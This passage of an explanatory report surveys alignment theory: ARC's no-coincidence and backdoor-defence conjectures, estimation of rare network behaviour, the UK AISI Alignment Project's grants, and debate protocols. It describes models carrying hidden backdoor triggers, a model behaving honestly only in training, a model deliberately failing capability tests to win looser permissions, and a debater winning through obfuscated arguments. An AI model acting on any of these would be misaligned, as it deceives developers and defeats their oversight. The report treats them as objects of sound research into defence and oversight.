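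The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can also run backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a program V, which receives C and an "advice string" π and runs in polynomial time, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
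- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

The advice string serves as the explanation, and V checks it. Neyman does not think the exact way of choosing a random circuit matters much, as long as the circuit is deep enough, but gives one method. The circuit has n² layers of n gates each. Each gate applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits to three randomly chosen wires.

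To see why the property would be an outrageous coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random shuffling of all strings of 3n bits. An input ending in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. Each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output ending in ten zeros. The expected number that do is about 1,024, and the chance that none does is about 10^(−445).

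A circuit that flips every bit has the property, because an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. Luck alone should not produce any circuit with the property when n = 20, since the formula gives a chance of about 10^(−455,000) and Neyman's recipe can produce fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits. The bit-flipping circuit has an obvious explanation, and the conjecture is that every other circuit with the property also has an explanation, which fits in a short string.

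V can't be as strict as a program that checks proofs. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. Since V must accept every circuit with the property, Neyman expects it to accept the untouched bits as a sufficient explanation. V would then also accept some circuits of this kind that lack the property.

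ARC had discarded two earlier versions of the conjecture.

| Circuit | Surprising property | Why ARC rejected or kept it |
|---|---|---|
| n bits to one bit | It always outputs 1 | Many deep random circuits give the same output whatever the input, and V could succeed by trying a few inputs |
| 2n bits to n bits | It never outputs all zeros | Trying inputs no longer works, but deep random circuits still don't behave like random functions |
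| 3n bits to 3n bits, reversible | No input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros | ARC knows of no such problem |

In effect, ARC acted as the breaker, looking for flaws in its own wording. Neyman acknowledges that a clever way of sampling inputs might make the published version trivial too, in which case ARC would want to revise it. A theorist who found such a method would solve the problem as written without learning anything about explanations, but would discover early that the wording was wrong.

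### What a theorist could hope to prove

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. A single input is enough to show that a circuit lacks property P, so deciding whether a circuit has the property is in coNP.

It is also as hard as anything in coNP. For any ordinary circuit A with n input bits, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings, x, y and z. The reversible circuit changes nothing if A(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if A(x) = 0, so it has property P exactly when A never outputs 1. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, rather than 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

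The 99% makes the conjecture much more plausible, but not easy to settle. If NP = coNP, then a suitable V exists, so refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A more realistic aim is to find a particular V that probably works.

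The clearest outside result is a forum post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, about replacing 99% with a figure closer to 100%. Suppose V wrongly accepts some circuits that lack the property. Complexity theory provides a way to translate any circuit C into another circuit, f(C), that lacks the property exactly when C is one of these mistakes. A stricter checker accepts C only if V accepts both circuits. It still accepts everything it should, because if C has the property then so does f(C). It also catches some of the old mistakes, provided that V rejects at least a fraction δ of their translations. After m rounds, V accepts at most

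0.01 · (1 − δ)^m

of the random circuits that lack the property. If δ is 0.1, 88 rounds reduce this to less than one in a million.

If each translation takes quadratic time, 88 rounds can multiply the exponent in V's running time by 2^88. V would still run in polynomial time for a fixed error rate, but no computer could run it. The result also depends on the assumption about δ, and Jacob Hilton of ARC did not see why that assumption should hold. The post's author was inclined to think the original conjecture false, while Hilton found even the amplified version plausible, so the result did little to narrow their disagreement.

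Outsiders also helped clarify the statement. V must accept the few random circuits that have property P, so one commenter asked whether the 99% referred only to circuits without it. Hilton answered that the two readings are equivalent if the fraction of random circuits with the property tends to zero, and agreed that the commenter's wording was a little more natural. If that fraction did not tend to zero, the property would not be a coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

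Hilton thought this very unlikely, because researchers conjecture that deep random reversible circuits are hard to distinguish from random permutations. Neyman cites Gay and colleagues' *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) as earlier work on such circuits. In cryptography, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore whether many small random changes could hide how a reversible circuit works while preserving what it computes.

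A circuit deliberately scrambled to hide its structure is not a counterexample to the conjecture, because the advice string can contain the original circuit and a record of the changes, which V can replay. The harder case would be a circuit that looks scrambled although nobody scrambled it.

Such a case would be hard to exhibit, because a proof that the circuit has the property would itself be an explanation. Neyman pointed out that a refutation could avoid this by showing that every possible V misses some circuit, without saying which one. ARC has also experimented with small circuits that have the property. Those it generated using a method a commenter suggested had very obvious structure, though this is weak evidence about large circuits.

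No proof or refutation of the conjecture had appeared by early December 2026. Neyman argued that complexity theorists should find it "compelling and deep", but the response so far has been mainly forum comments and one conditional result. ARC had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time before publishing it.

### Defending against backdoors and learning

ARC's other conjecture comes from a paper on backdoors, which are changes that make a model misbehave on a particular input called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used them as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly later. Instead of asking what the model knows, they asked whether a defender could recognise the trigger when it arrived. They defined this as a game over a class of functions, each of which answers yes or no to n-bit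 inputs:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

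The attacker can't choose the trigger, because otherwise nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one. A class is efficiently defendable if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, whenever ε is smaller than 1 divided by some fixed polynomial in n and 1/δ.

Learning is a different task. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm, given random inputs with their correct answers, can find a rule that is very likely to be right on nearly all new inputs. The algorithm must do this for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs.

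Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender learns a new rule from a modest number of the suspect function's answers, then checks whether the rule and the function agree on the suspicious input. If the function has a backdoor, a small sample will usually miss the inputs the attacker changed, so the new rule will resemble the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

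They conjecture that the reverse fails: if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, then some class of functions that can be evaluated in polynomial time is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

They proved a version of this for programs that can consult an unlimited supply of random bits. A set of 2^n random functions can't be learned, because the functions have no pattern. But almost any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find one that closely resembles f, and the defender wins by default. A real computer couldn't store so many random bits, but it could use a pseudorandom function, which produces random-looking answers from a short key. The remaining difficulty is that two keys might give nearly the same function, which Christiano and colleagues thought "might not be too challenging" to overcome.

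They considered it more important to find a natural class with the same properties. Decision trees, which reach an answer by asking about one bit at a time, show why one might exist. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, inputs are uniformly random, and f* differs from f on at most 2^(−40) of inputs. A random input follows a path of 20 or more questions at most 1,000/2^20 of the time, or about 0.1%. If the trigger's path has length a in f and length b in f*, the two trees disagree on at least 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. The path in f is almost always shorter than 20 questions, in which case the path in f* must be longer than 20. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes 20 or more questions, without learning anything about the tree.

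This defence looks at how the function reaches its answer, which is what ARC hoped to do with neural networks. But Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that its structure reveals nothing. They proposed circuits of logarithmic depth as a natural class between these extremes. Such circuits are hard to learn under a cryptographic assumption, but nobody knew whether they were defendable.

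The paper appeared at a theoretical computer science conference in 2025. Outside researchers Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) concurrently studied a related question in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their defender can query a suspect model but not look inside it, and tries to produce correct answers without deciding whether a backdoor exists. They argue that this can be easier than learning from scratch, because the defender can choose which inputs to query.

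*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can insert a backdoor only through the labels in the training data. The model then has to learn which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this result. But a developer who fears that a model is hiding its behaviour is unlikely to have a good collection of labelled triggers. Neither paper settles ARC's conjecture or the question about logarithmic depth, and no answer to either had appeared by early December 2026.

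### Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

ARC's recent work has the more measurable goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how ARC reached this goal in 2026 for one kind of network. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network that alternates between multiplying by weights and applying a fixed function to each number. ARC estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights over random inputs.

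Sampling needs roughly 1/ε² runs to estimate the average to within about ε. In a network of fixed depth with n units in each layer, those runs take time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², because it passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

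The results for rare events matter more for safety. With 10,000 samples, an event that happens once in a million runs will probably not appear. Using a similar amount of computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%. It often took longer in practice, though, because ARC had not optimised it for real hardware, and the computation it needs grows faster with depth than sampling's does.

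The basic algorithm was already in an appendix to the 2022 paper, but ARC found the details that made it accurate only after setting out to beat random sampling. This is good evidence that problem lists should include benchmarks. With the new question, researchers can score an estimator against random sampling instead of judging it partly by intuition, as they had to with the 2022 question.

ARC has since returned to contests on this basis. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. The organisers can check each entry's estimates against the right answers, so they should have to make far fewer judgment calls than ARC did in the earlier contest.

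The method does not yet work on trained networks, where training creates patterns that the algorithm does not account for. ARC suspects that it could give the algorithm "advice" about which patterns to track, and update that advice after each training step. The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether similar advice always exists, but ARC also needs a way to find it.

### From ARC's conjectures to AISI's list

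Geoffrey Irving of AISI had commented on drafts of the backdoor paper, which is one likely way ARC's questions reached AISI. Kumar (2025) says in *contributing to an open problems list* that ARC also contributed questions about heuristic arguments to a list for ODYSSEY, an alignment theory conference.

The Alignment Project included three of ARC's questions in its August 2025 list. It asked theorists to prove the no-coincidence conjecture, to find a natural class that is defendable but not learnable, and to find ways to estimate the probability of rare events. For the last question, AISI would welcome even an algorithm too slow to use, and ARC's work on random networks is a partial answer.

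The wording of the other two could mislead a theorist. One is "Prove the computational no-coincidence conjecture", but Neyman thinks a proof probably doesn't exist even if the conjecture is true. It would be more useful to ask for a candidate V, or for a refutation that assumes some standard conjecture in cryptography. Complexity theorists often prove conditional results, and such a refutation would not have to settle P versus NP first. In the entry on backdoors, AISI asks for a "natural" class but does not define the word, and someone who proved ARC's conjecture with an artificial class would not have answered AISI's question.

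The list also presents the conjectures without the problem that led to them. AISI says heuristic arguments are worth studying because many claims about AI systems, such as those about rare failures, will fall short of proof. The entry does not mention honest reporters or the vault, so a newcomer could work on it without learning why ARC wanted the answer.

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives the best case that an answer would help. Christiano, who returned that year as executive director, wants to explain why a network does well in training and use the explanation to predict when it will stop doing well. For example, if a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, a good explanation would include that fact. The plan depends on such explanations existing, and the no-coincidence conjecture is ARC's most precise statement of why they should exist. Neyman wrote that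 if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. A refutation could therefore save ARC years of work, unless it depended on a flaw in the conjecture's wording.

A proof would help less. Christiano already thinks explanations very likely exist, but he also thinks finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. The conjecture does not address that difficulty, since V only checks explanations it is given. V might also accept strings that reveal nothing about the circuit's structure. Nobody has shown that a result about reversible circuits would carry over to a network trained on human text.

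The backdoor conjecture is further from the original problem. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC acknowledged that the strength of the analogy limits what the results can show. In the game, the trigger is random, but a deceptive model would act on whatever signs of deployment it had learned to recognise. A defence that works by learning a new rule is also unconvincing if learning produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore like versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was made, as a developer with the full training record would.

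Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months by trying to explain trained networks. That is probably sooner than anyone will settle the no-coincidence conjecture.

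## Recruiting theorists with grants: the Alignment Project

AISI put far more money behind its list than ARC had, and its grants paid for work that researchers planned to do. The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The £15 million was still much less than the £59 million that another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was spending on its own programme.

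### What AISI offered

Besides grants of up to £1 million, AISI offered cloud computing credits worth £5 million in total, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Someone who proves theorems has little use for the credits. A theorist probably needs a person at AISI who can explain what a loosely worded problem means, since most of the complexity-theory problems are not yet stated precisely enough to prove or refute.

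Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first submitted a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to rewrite their proposals with a "research sponsor" from AISI, before a separate panel judged them. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the panel, in case they favoured the proposals they had worked on.

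Proposals had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and to come from a team that could do the work. "Actionable" meant having tangible outputs and a route to practical use, which is hard to promise for a lower bound in complexity theory. AISI also paid monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones, although theorists can't predict when they will finish a proof. But it had no preference between theory and experiment and accepted papers as deliverables, so a sensible sponsor could probably find milestones that a mathematician could meet. More surprisingly, AISI refused to pay for training. It welcomed people who were only beginning to explore alignment, yet expected every team to have the necessary skills already.

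Two of the fund's seven advisers, Shafi Goldwasser of UC Berkeley and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, are theoretical computer scientists. Both supported the fund because it sought provable guarantees. Lincoln's reason, as quoted by UK AISI, is that a solution to alignment has to be "robust to optimization pressure", meaning it must hold up when a capable system searches for ways around it. A complexity theorist who had never heard of AISI would know of Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, and her involvement may have made up for some of the prestige that alignment problems lack. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) announced Lincoln's role and the terms of the grants, but it appeared three weeks after applications had closed.

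AISI also organised an invitation-only conference in central London from 29 to 31 October 2025 and offered some help towards travel. Irving (2025) advertised it in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a post on a chat forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. He wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never done so. When a reader asked "Why complexity theory?", he replied with links to the problem list.

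The London conference came too late to bring newcomers into the first round of grants. It opened seven weeks after the deadline for the short form and two weeks after full proposals were due.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 winning projects came from eight countries.

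| Stage | Proposals | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form | More than 800 | | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | At most 12.6% | At most 12.6% |
| Funded | 60 | 59.4% | At most 7.5% |

AISI therefore did most of its selecting before applicants had spoken to a sponsor. It also gave itself only a week to do this, from 10 to 17 September. At up to 1,200 words each, 800 forms could total nearly a million words. Reviewers this rushed will probably be least fair to outsiders, who are the most likely to describe a good idea in unfamiliar terms.

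AISI then rejected roughly 700 applicants without individual feedback. ARC had far fewer proposals, but it published a counterexample to each family of ideas it rejected. AISI could have done something similar with little effort, for instance by describing the most common reasons mathematicians' proposals failed.

It is unclear how much money the 60 projects received. By February 2026, when AISI announced the grants, new partners had joined and OpenAI alone had added £5.6 million. AISI's announcement and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the new total of £27 million as available funding. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The average grant was about £450,000 if 60 projects shared £27 million, or £250,000 if they shared only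 the original £15 million, which would have left money for another round.

### What the grants paid for

A funder would want to know how many of the 60 projects are theoretical, how many take up a listed problem, and how many have leaders who were new to alignment. Too few individual awards have been announced to make any of these counts. AISI's announcement describes three projects. Six more appear in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, the Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (TSE, 2026), and announcements by two research institutes, Amii (2026) in Canada and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany.

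| Leaders | Subject | Nearest topic on AISI's list |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, a nonprofit | An AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Prover-verifier games |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Rules and incentives for AI systems | Robust mechanism design |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Making the results of training more predictable | Training dynamics |
| Ben Van Roy | A mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerous system | Generalisation and inductive bias |
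| John Duchi | What data an AI needs in order to reflect honest human preferences | Preference learning |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Robust mechanism design |
| Linglong Kong | Correcting bad behaviour by training a model while it is in use | Online training |
| Bei Jiang | Statistical measurement of rare failures | Estimating rare events |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Whether models can tell that they are being tested | Situational awareness |

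Three or four of these projects look mainly mathematical. They match broad areas of the list, but none of the descriptions mentions a numbered problem. AISI's form did not ask for one, only for the research area a proposal mostly belonged to. AISI also welcomed proposals on unlisted problems, and each funder in the coalition could apply its own criteria. So even AISI may not know how many of the projects its list prompted. Anyone running a similar fund could find out by asking applicants which listed problem, if any, led to their proposal and whether they had worked on alignment before.

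Some of the winners were not newcomers. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, was already prominent in AI safety and is one of the fund's advisers. AISI said the advisers' job was to guide the fund's direction, and that it would consider conflicts of interest when assessing proposals.

The fund's early results include experiments as well as theory. The fund helped pay for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an empirical paper on a stage of training meant to improve a model's alignment.

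### Bergemann and Morris: incentives for a model that hides its abilities

Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules for people who know things that the rule-maker doesn't, such as bidders in an auction. On its economics page, UK AISI cites Bergemann and Morris and asks whether their work on robust mechanism design could relax the assumptions behind alignment proposals. Bergemann and Morris later won a grant to apply mechanism design to AI. This is consistent with the list having worked, although AISI may also have approached them directly.

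Their first paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), came out about six months after AISI announced the grants. It assumes that a developer knows neither a model's preferences nor its abilities. The model can deliberately fail a test it is able to pass, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond its abilities. The developer tests the model and then decides which actions to permit.

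In their examples, the right action is a number, θ, which the model observes and the developer does not. If the model chooses action a, the developer's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the model's is −(a − θ − b)². The model's payoff is therefore highest when it overshoots θ by its bias, b, and the developer can limit the damage by capping the action. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer knows b, which is positive and below one half, the best cap is 1 − b. For example, the best cap is 0.9 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.7 for a bias of 0.3.

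Now suppose that the developer doesn't know which model it has. The strong model can take actions up to 1 and the weak one only up to 0.95, so the developer asks for an action of 1 as a test. There are two cases:

- If the strong model has the smaller bias, the test works. The strong model passes and gets the cap of 0.9. The weak model would like that cap too, but it can't pass.
- If the strong model has the larger bias, passing would earn it the tighter cap of 0.7. It fails on purpose and gets the cap of 0.9 meant for the weak model.

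Bergemann and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where ability and bias vary together. When more capable models are less biased, the developer does as well as if it knew everything about the model. When more capable models are more biased, the developer can do no better than give every model the same permissions, so testing does not help. AI companies already use test results to decide how widely to deploy a model, so they rely on an assumption about how ability and bias are related.

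This work does not quite match what AISI asked for. The listed problem based on Carroll's theorem allows for actions nobody anticipated, including very harmful ones, whereas Bergemann and colleagues assume that the developer knows every action any model might take and has definite beliefs about which models can take them.

They come closer to another entry, which asks how to model "more capable" when weaker AIs supervise stronger ones. They define capability as the actions a system can take and the information it can get. They prove that a developer can get a weak monitor to set rewards under which a stronger system does exactly what the human wants, even without knowing the monitor's bias. The proof assumes that the monitor can see the stronger system's bias, for instance by reading its reasoning.

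The paper has already interested at least one economist outside the project. Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* reports that it went viral on social media, which is rare for mechanism-design theory. Bergemann and colleagues admit that their model is static, and the article's author, who works on electricity markets, suggests a way past this limitation. In some markets, heaters and batteries bid for power every few minutes. If too many bid at once, the price rises and demand falls again. The author is now writing an academic paper on what people who govern AI could learn from this. Funding well-known researchers can thus draw in others who never applied for a grant.

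### Silverstein and Ganguli: a more predictable way to train

The Stanford project is closer to the list's wording. On its learning-theory page, UK AISI notes that two training runs on the same kind of network can produce very different results, perhaps one harmless and the other deceptive. It asks which conditions reliably lead to which result, and which optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights, do most to favour helpful over deceptive behaviour.

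Silverstein and Ganguli are studying an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Energy Conserving Descent is designed to follow a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to work out which solutions are likely and change those probabilities. The project will test the method at a meaningful scale and examine whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones.

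This is weaker evidence that the list changed anyone's plans. The optimiser already existed, and a faster and more predictable one would appeal to anybody who trains neural networks. The researchers may have answered a call close to their existing work, as Myers would predict. The grant could still be a good one, since AISI benefits from a method that someone else paid to develop. Without the grant, the researchers would have been least likely to do the work on steering towards aligned solutions, so a funder should look there for the effect of the money.

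### The second round

The government said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. UK AISI still expected this in March, according to *Our priority research areas*. By August, the fund's website said AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants. UK AISI's *Grants* describes one alternative, the Challenge Fund, but that fund pays at most £200,000 per project and concentrates on security problems such as cyberattacks and misuse.

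The notice gave no reason for the change. If the first round used up the £27 million, AISI would have needed new money. It may also have been short of sponsors, because Irving and some of his colleagues founded Resolution that year.

The change matters because academics plan several years ahead. AISI's guidance refers to a four-year PhD, but the fund recommended projects of 6 to 24 months and would support a student only for that time. Amii's two researchers each received $165,000 for one year, with an option to extend for another. The ELLIS Institute's grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. Grants like these suit a professor who can move an existing student or postdoc onto a new problem. Starting a new student on alignment would be risky without some prospect of money for the later years.

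At AISI's webinar in August 2025, applicants asked how they could recruit anyone when projects were supposed to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. AISI agreed to let them build hiring time into their plans. It also told them that they could revise rejected proposals and resubmit them in a future round, but this option became much less useful when the second round did not open.

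A single round favours people who already have a suitable idea. A theorist who first saw the list on launch day had 42 days, many of them in August, to choose a problem, learn enough about it to write a convincing page and find collaborators. Someone from outside the field would benefit most from a second attempt. A funder with £27 million that wanted to attract newcomers might do better to announce at the start that it would hold two smaller rounds, a year apart, with the conference between them.

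If superintelligence is only a few years away, as Resolution's founders think it may be, a programme built around four-year doctorates could finish too late. That is a reason to keep individual projects short, but not to give applicants only one chance.

### Hiring a theorist directly

In 2022, OpenAI instead recruited Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin. Its alignment team was especially interested in whether famous theorems about interactive proofs could help people supervise AI. One of these, IP = PSPACE, shows that a weak verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning an all-powerful prover it does not trust. The team wanted to know whether a person could similarly get the truth from a far more capable AI.

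Aaronson saw that the theorems apply only to claims already stated mathematically, and "this AI will do what I want" is not such a claim. Stating it mathematically may be most of the problem. An applicant to the Alignment Project would have had to turn this question into deliverables and a timetable, whereas an employee can spend months finding out whether the question makes sense.

That freedom doesn't guarantee an answer. Aaronson's main project at OpenAI was a way to watermark AI-written text, which is useful but has little to do with interactive proofs.

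He has kept thinking about alignment, however, and some of his problems come from people he knows. Eric Neyman of ARC told him about one involving the record of a model's training. The full record might help someone understand the model, but it is enormous, so Neyman asked whether a short digest would always work as well. Mathematically, x is the record and f(x), a shorter string, is the model. The question is whether some digest of x, about as short as the model and easy to compute, makes the same properties of the model easy to work out as the full record does.

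Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes, p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N. Anyone who has x can easily compute the remainder of cˣ for other numbers c. The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest that allows the same thing. If p = 3 and q = 11, for example, then N = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20, so the digest of 1,000,003 is 3. Both 5^1,000,003 and 5³ leave a remainder of 26 when divided by 33. But finding this digest apparently requires factoring N, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer when the primes are large. It is not yet clear whether some other short digest would work.

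Neyman did not need to publish the problem to get this response, because he already knew someone who understood both the mathematics and the reason for asking. An organisation can build only so many such relationships, and it has to know whom to approach. An open call can reach people no recruiter would have thought of, as ARC's contest did when Sam Marks entered it while studying number theory.

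## What theorists proved about debate

Most of the theorems about debate that appeared between June 2025 and November 2026 respond to a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020, which is that a real debater may know a claim is false and still be unable to find the mistake. This problem didn't arise in the prime-counting example because the theory assumes Bob has unlimited computing power, so he could always tell which half of Alice's claim was wrong. Buhl and colleagues say that debate needs a solution to this problem, among other things, before it can support a safety case.

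### Arguments that are too hard to refute

Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters can run the Miller-Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime but doesn't find its factors. So both know that Alice is wrong about at least one range. But Bob can't tell which one without factoring x, which would take far too long.

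If Bob guesses, Alice splits the range he chose into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. She will almost certainly end up defending a tiny range that really contains no factor, and the judge will declare her the winner. Producing this obfuscated argument takes her almost no effort. Barnes also ran into obfuscation in debates between people, so the problem arises outside number theory too.

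An earlier solution avoided splitting claims. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For example, an AI that proposed a large software change would have to explain every part of it in advance, including the parts nobody doubted.

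### Giving Bob an easier task

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into sub-claims, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Instead, Bob, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

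In each round, Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim is compared with the estimate that his new estimates imply for it. If the two differ in the direction Alice predicted, she wins the difference from Bob; otherwise, she loses it to him. The last comparison is with the human's answer.

This scoring makes obfuscation unprofitable. Suppose that one of ten sub-claims is false, that neither debater knows which, and that a person can judge all ten. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time. The other time she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

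0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that the estimate is too high does no better. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob always has a set of estimates that Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. They construct Bob step by step, starting from uniform guesses and at each step correcting an error that Alice could exploit.

An honest Alice also has to be able to beat a dishonest Bob, and stability makes this possible. Suppose ρ is 4 and the main claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of only 60%, an error of 0.4. To look consistent, he has to be wrong by at least 0.1 about one of the sub-claims, and Alice picks that one. In the next round he has to be wrong by at least 0.025 about something. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so they are now 16 times as high as at the start. When the human exposes the last error, Bob loses 16 × 0.025 = 0.4, as much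 as if Alice had exposed the whole error at once.

With a ρ of 1,000, Bob could shrink the same error to 0.0000004 in two rounds, but the stakes would have to grow a thousandfold each round, leaving almost no reward for the opening answer. If the last round has a stake of 1 and the debate has d levels, an honest Alice can count on an average payoff of about 1/ρ^(d+1). For three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and one trillionth when ρ is 1,000, which is too small for any training process to learn much from.

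An Alice who sometimes lies receives at most that payoff multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. In principle, developers could therefore tell from her average payoff whether training had worked, without knowing any of the answers.

### What prover-estimator debate leaves open

The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so a trained Alice can still give a false answer to a particular question and win. Bob's estimates also depend on Alice's strategy. The proof fixes her strategy first and then builds a Bob to match, an arrangement that game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training.

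Alice must also know the right answer to every sub-claim she uses, and Bob must be roughly as capable as she is. A reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where a flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the theory assumes two copies of the same model, or something close to it. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

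Barnes made a more basic objection in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post about the paper. She admired the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original description of the problem. She argued that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is to accept long, delicate arguments that are honest while rejecting obfuscated ones that look the same. She thought prover-estimator debate gives no useful answer in either case.

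Barnes also suggested that a better protocol might test whether someone who understands an argument can quickly find a mistake planted in it. A mathematician can often do this for an honest proof by identifying which lemma has become false, but nobody can do it for the argument about the factors of x. A protocol that detected this difference could trust some unstable arguments. Irving agreed with her assessment, while Jacob Pfau of AISI thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should see the new result as a significant advance. Barnes also found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. The 2026 revision kept the title, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

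### Rejecting sensitive arguments

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. Alice and Bob first agree on a rule for combining answers to sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit for how sensitive an argument may be. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Her answers must support her claim under the agreed rule.
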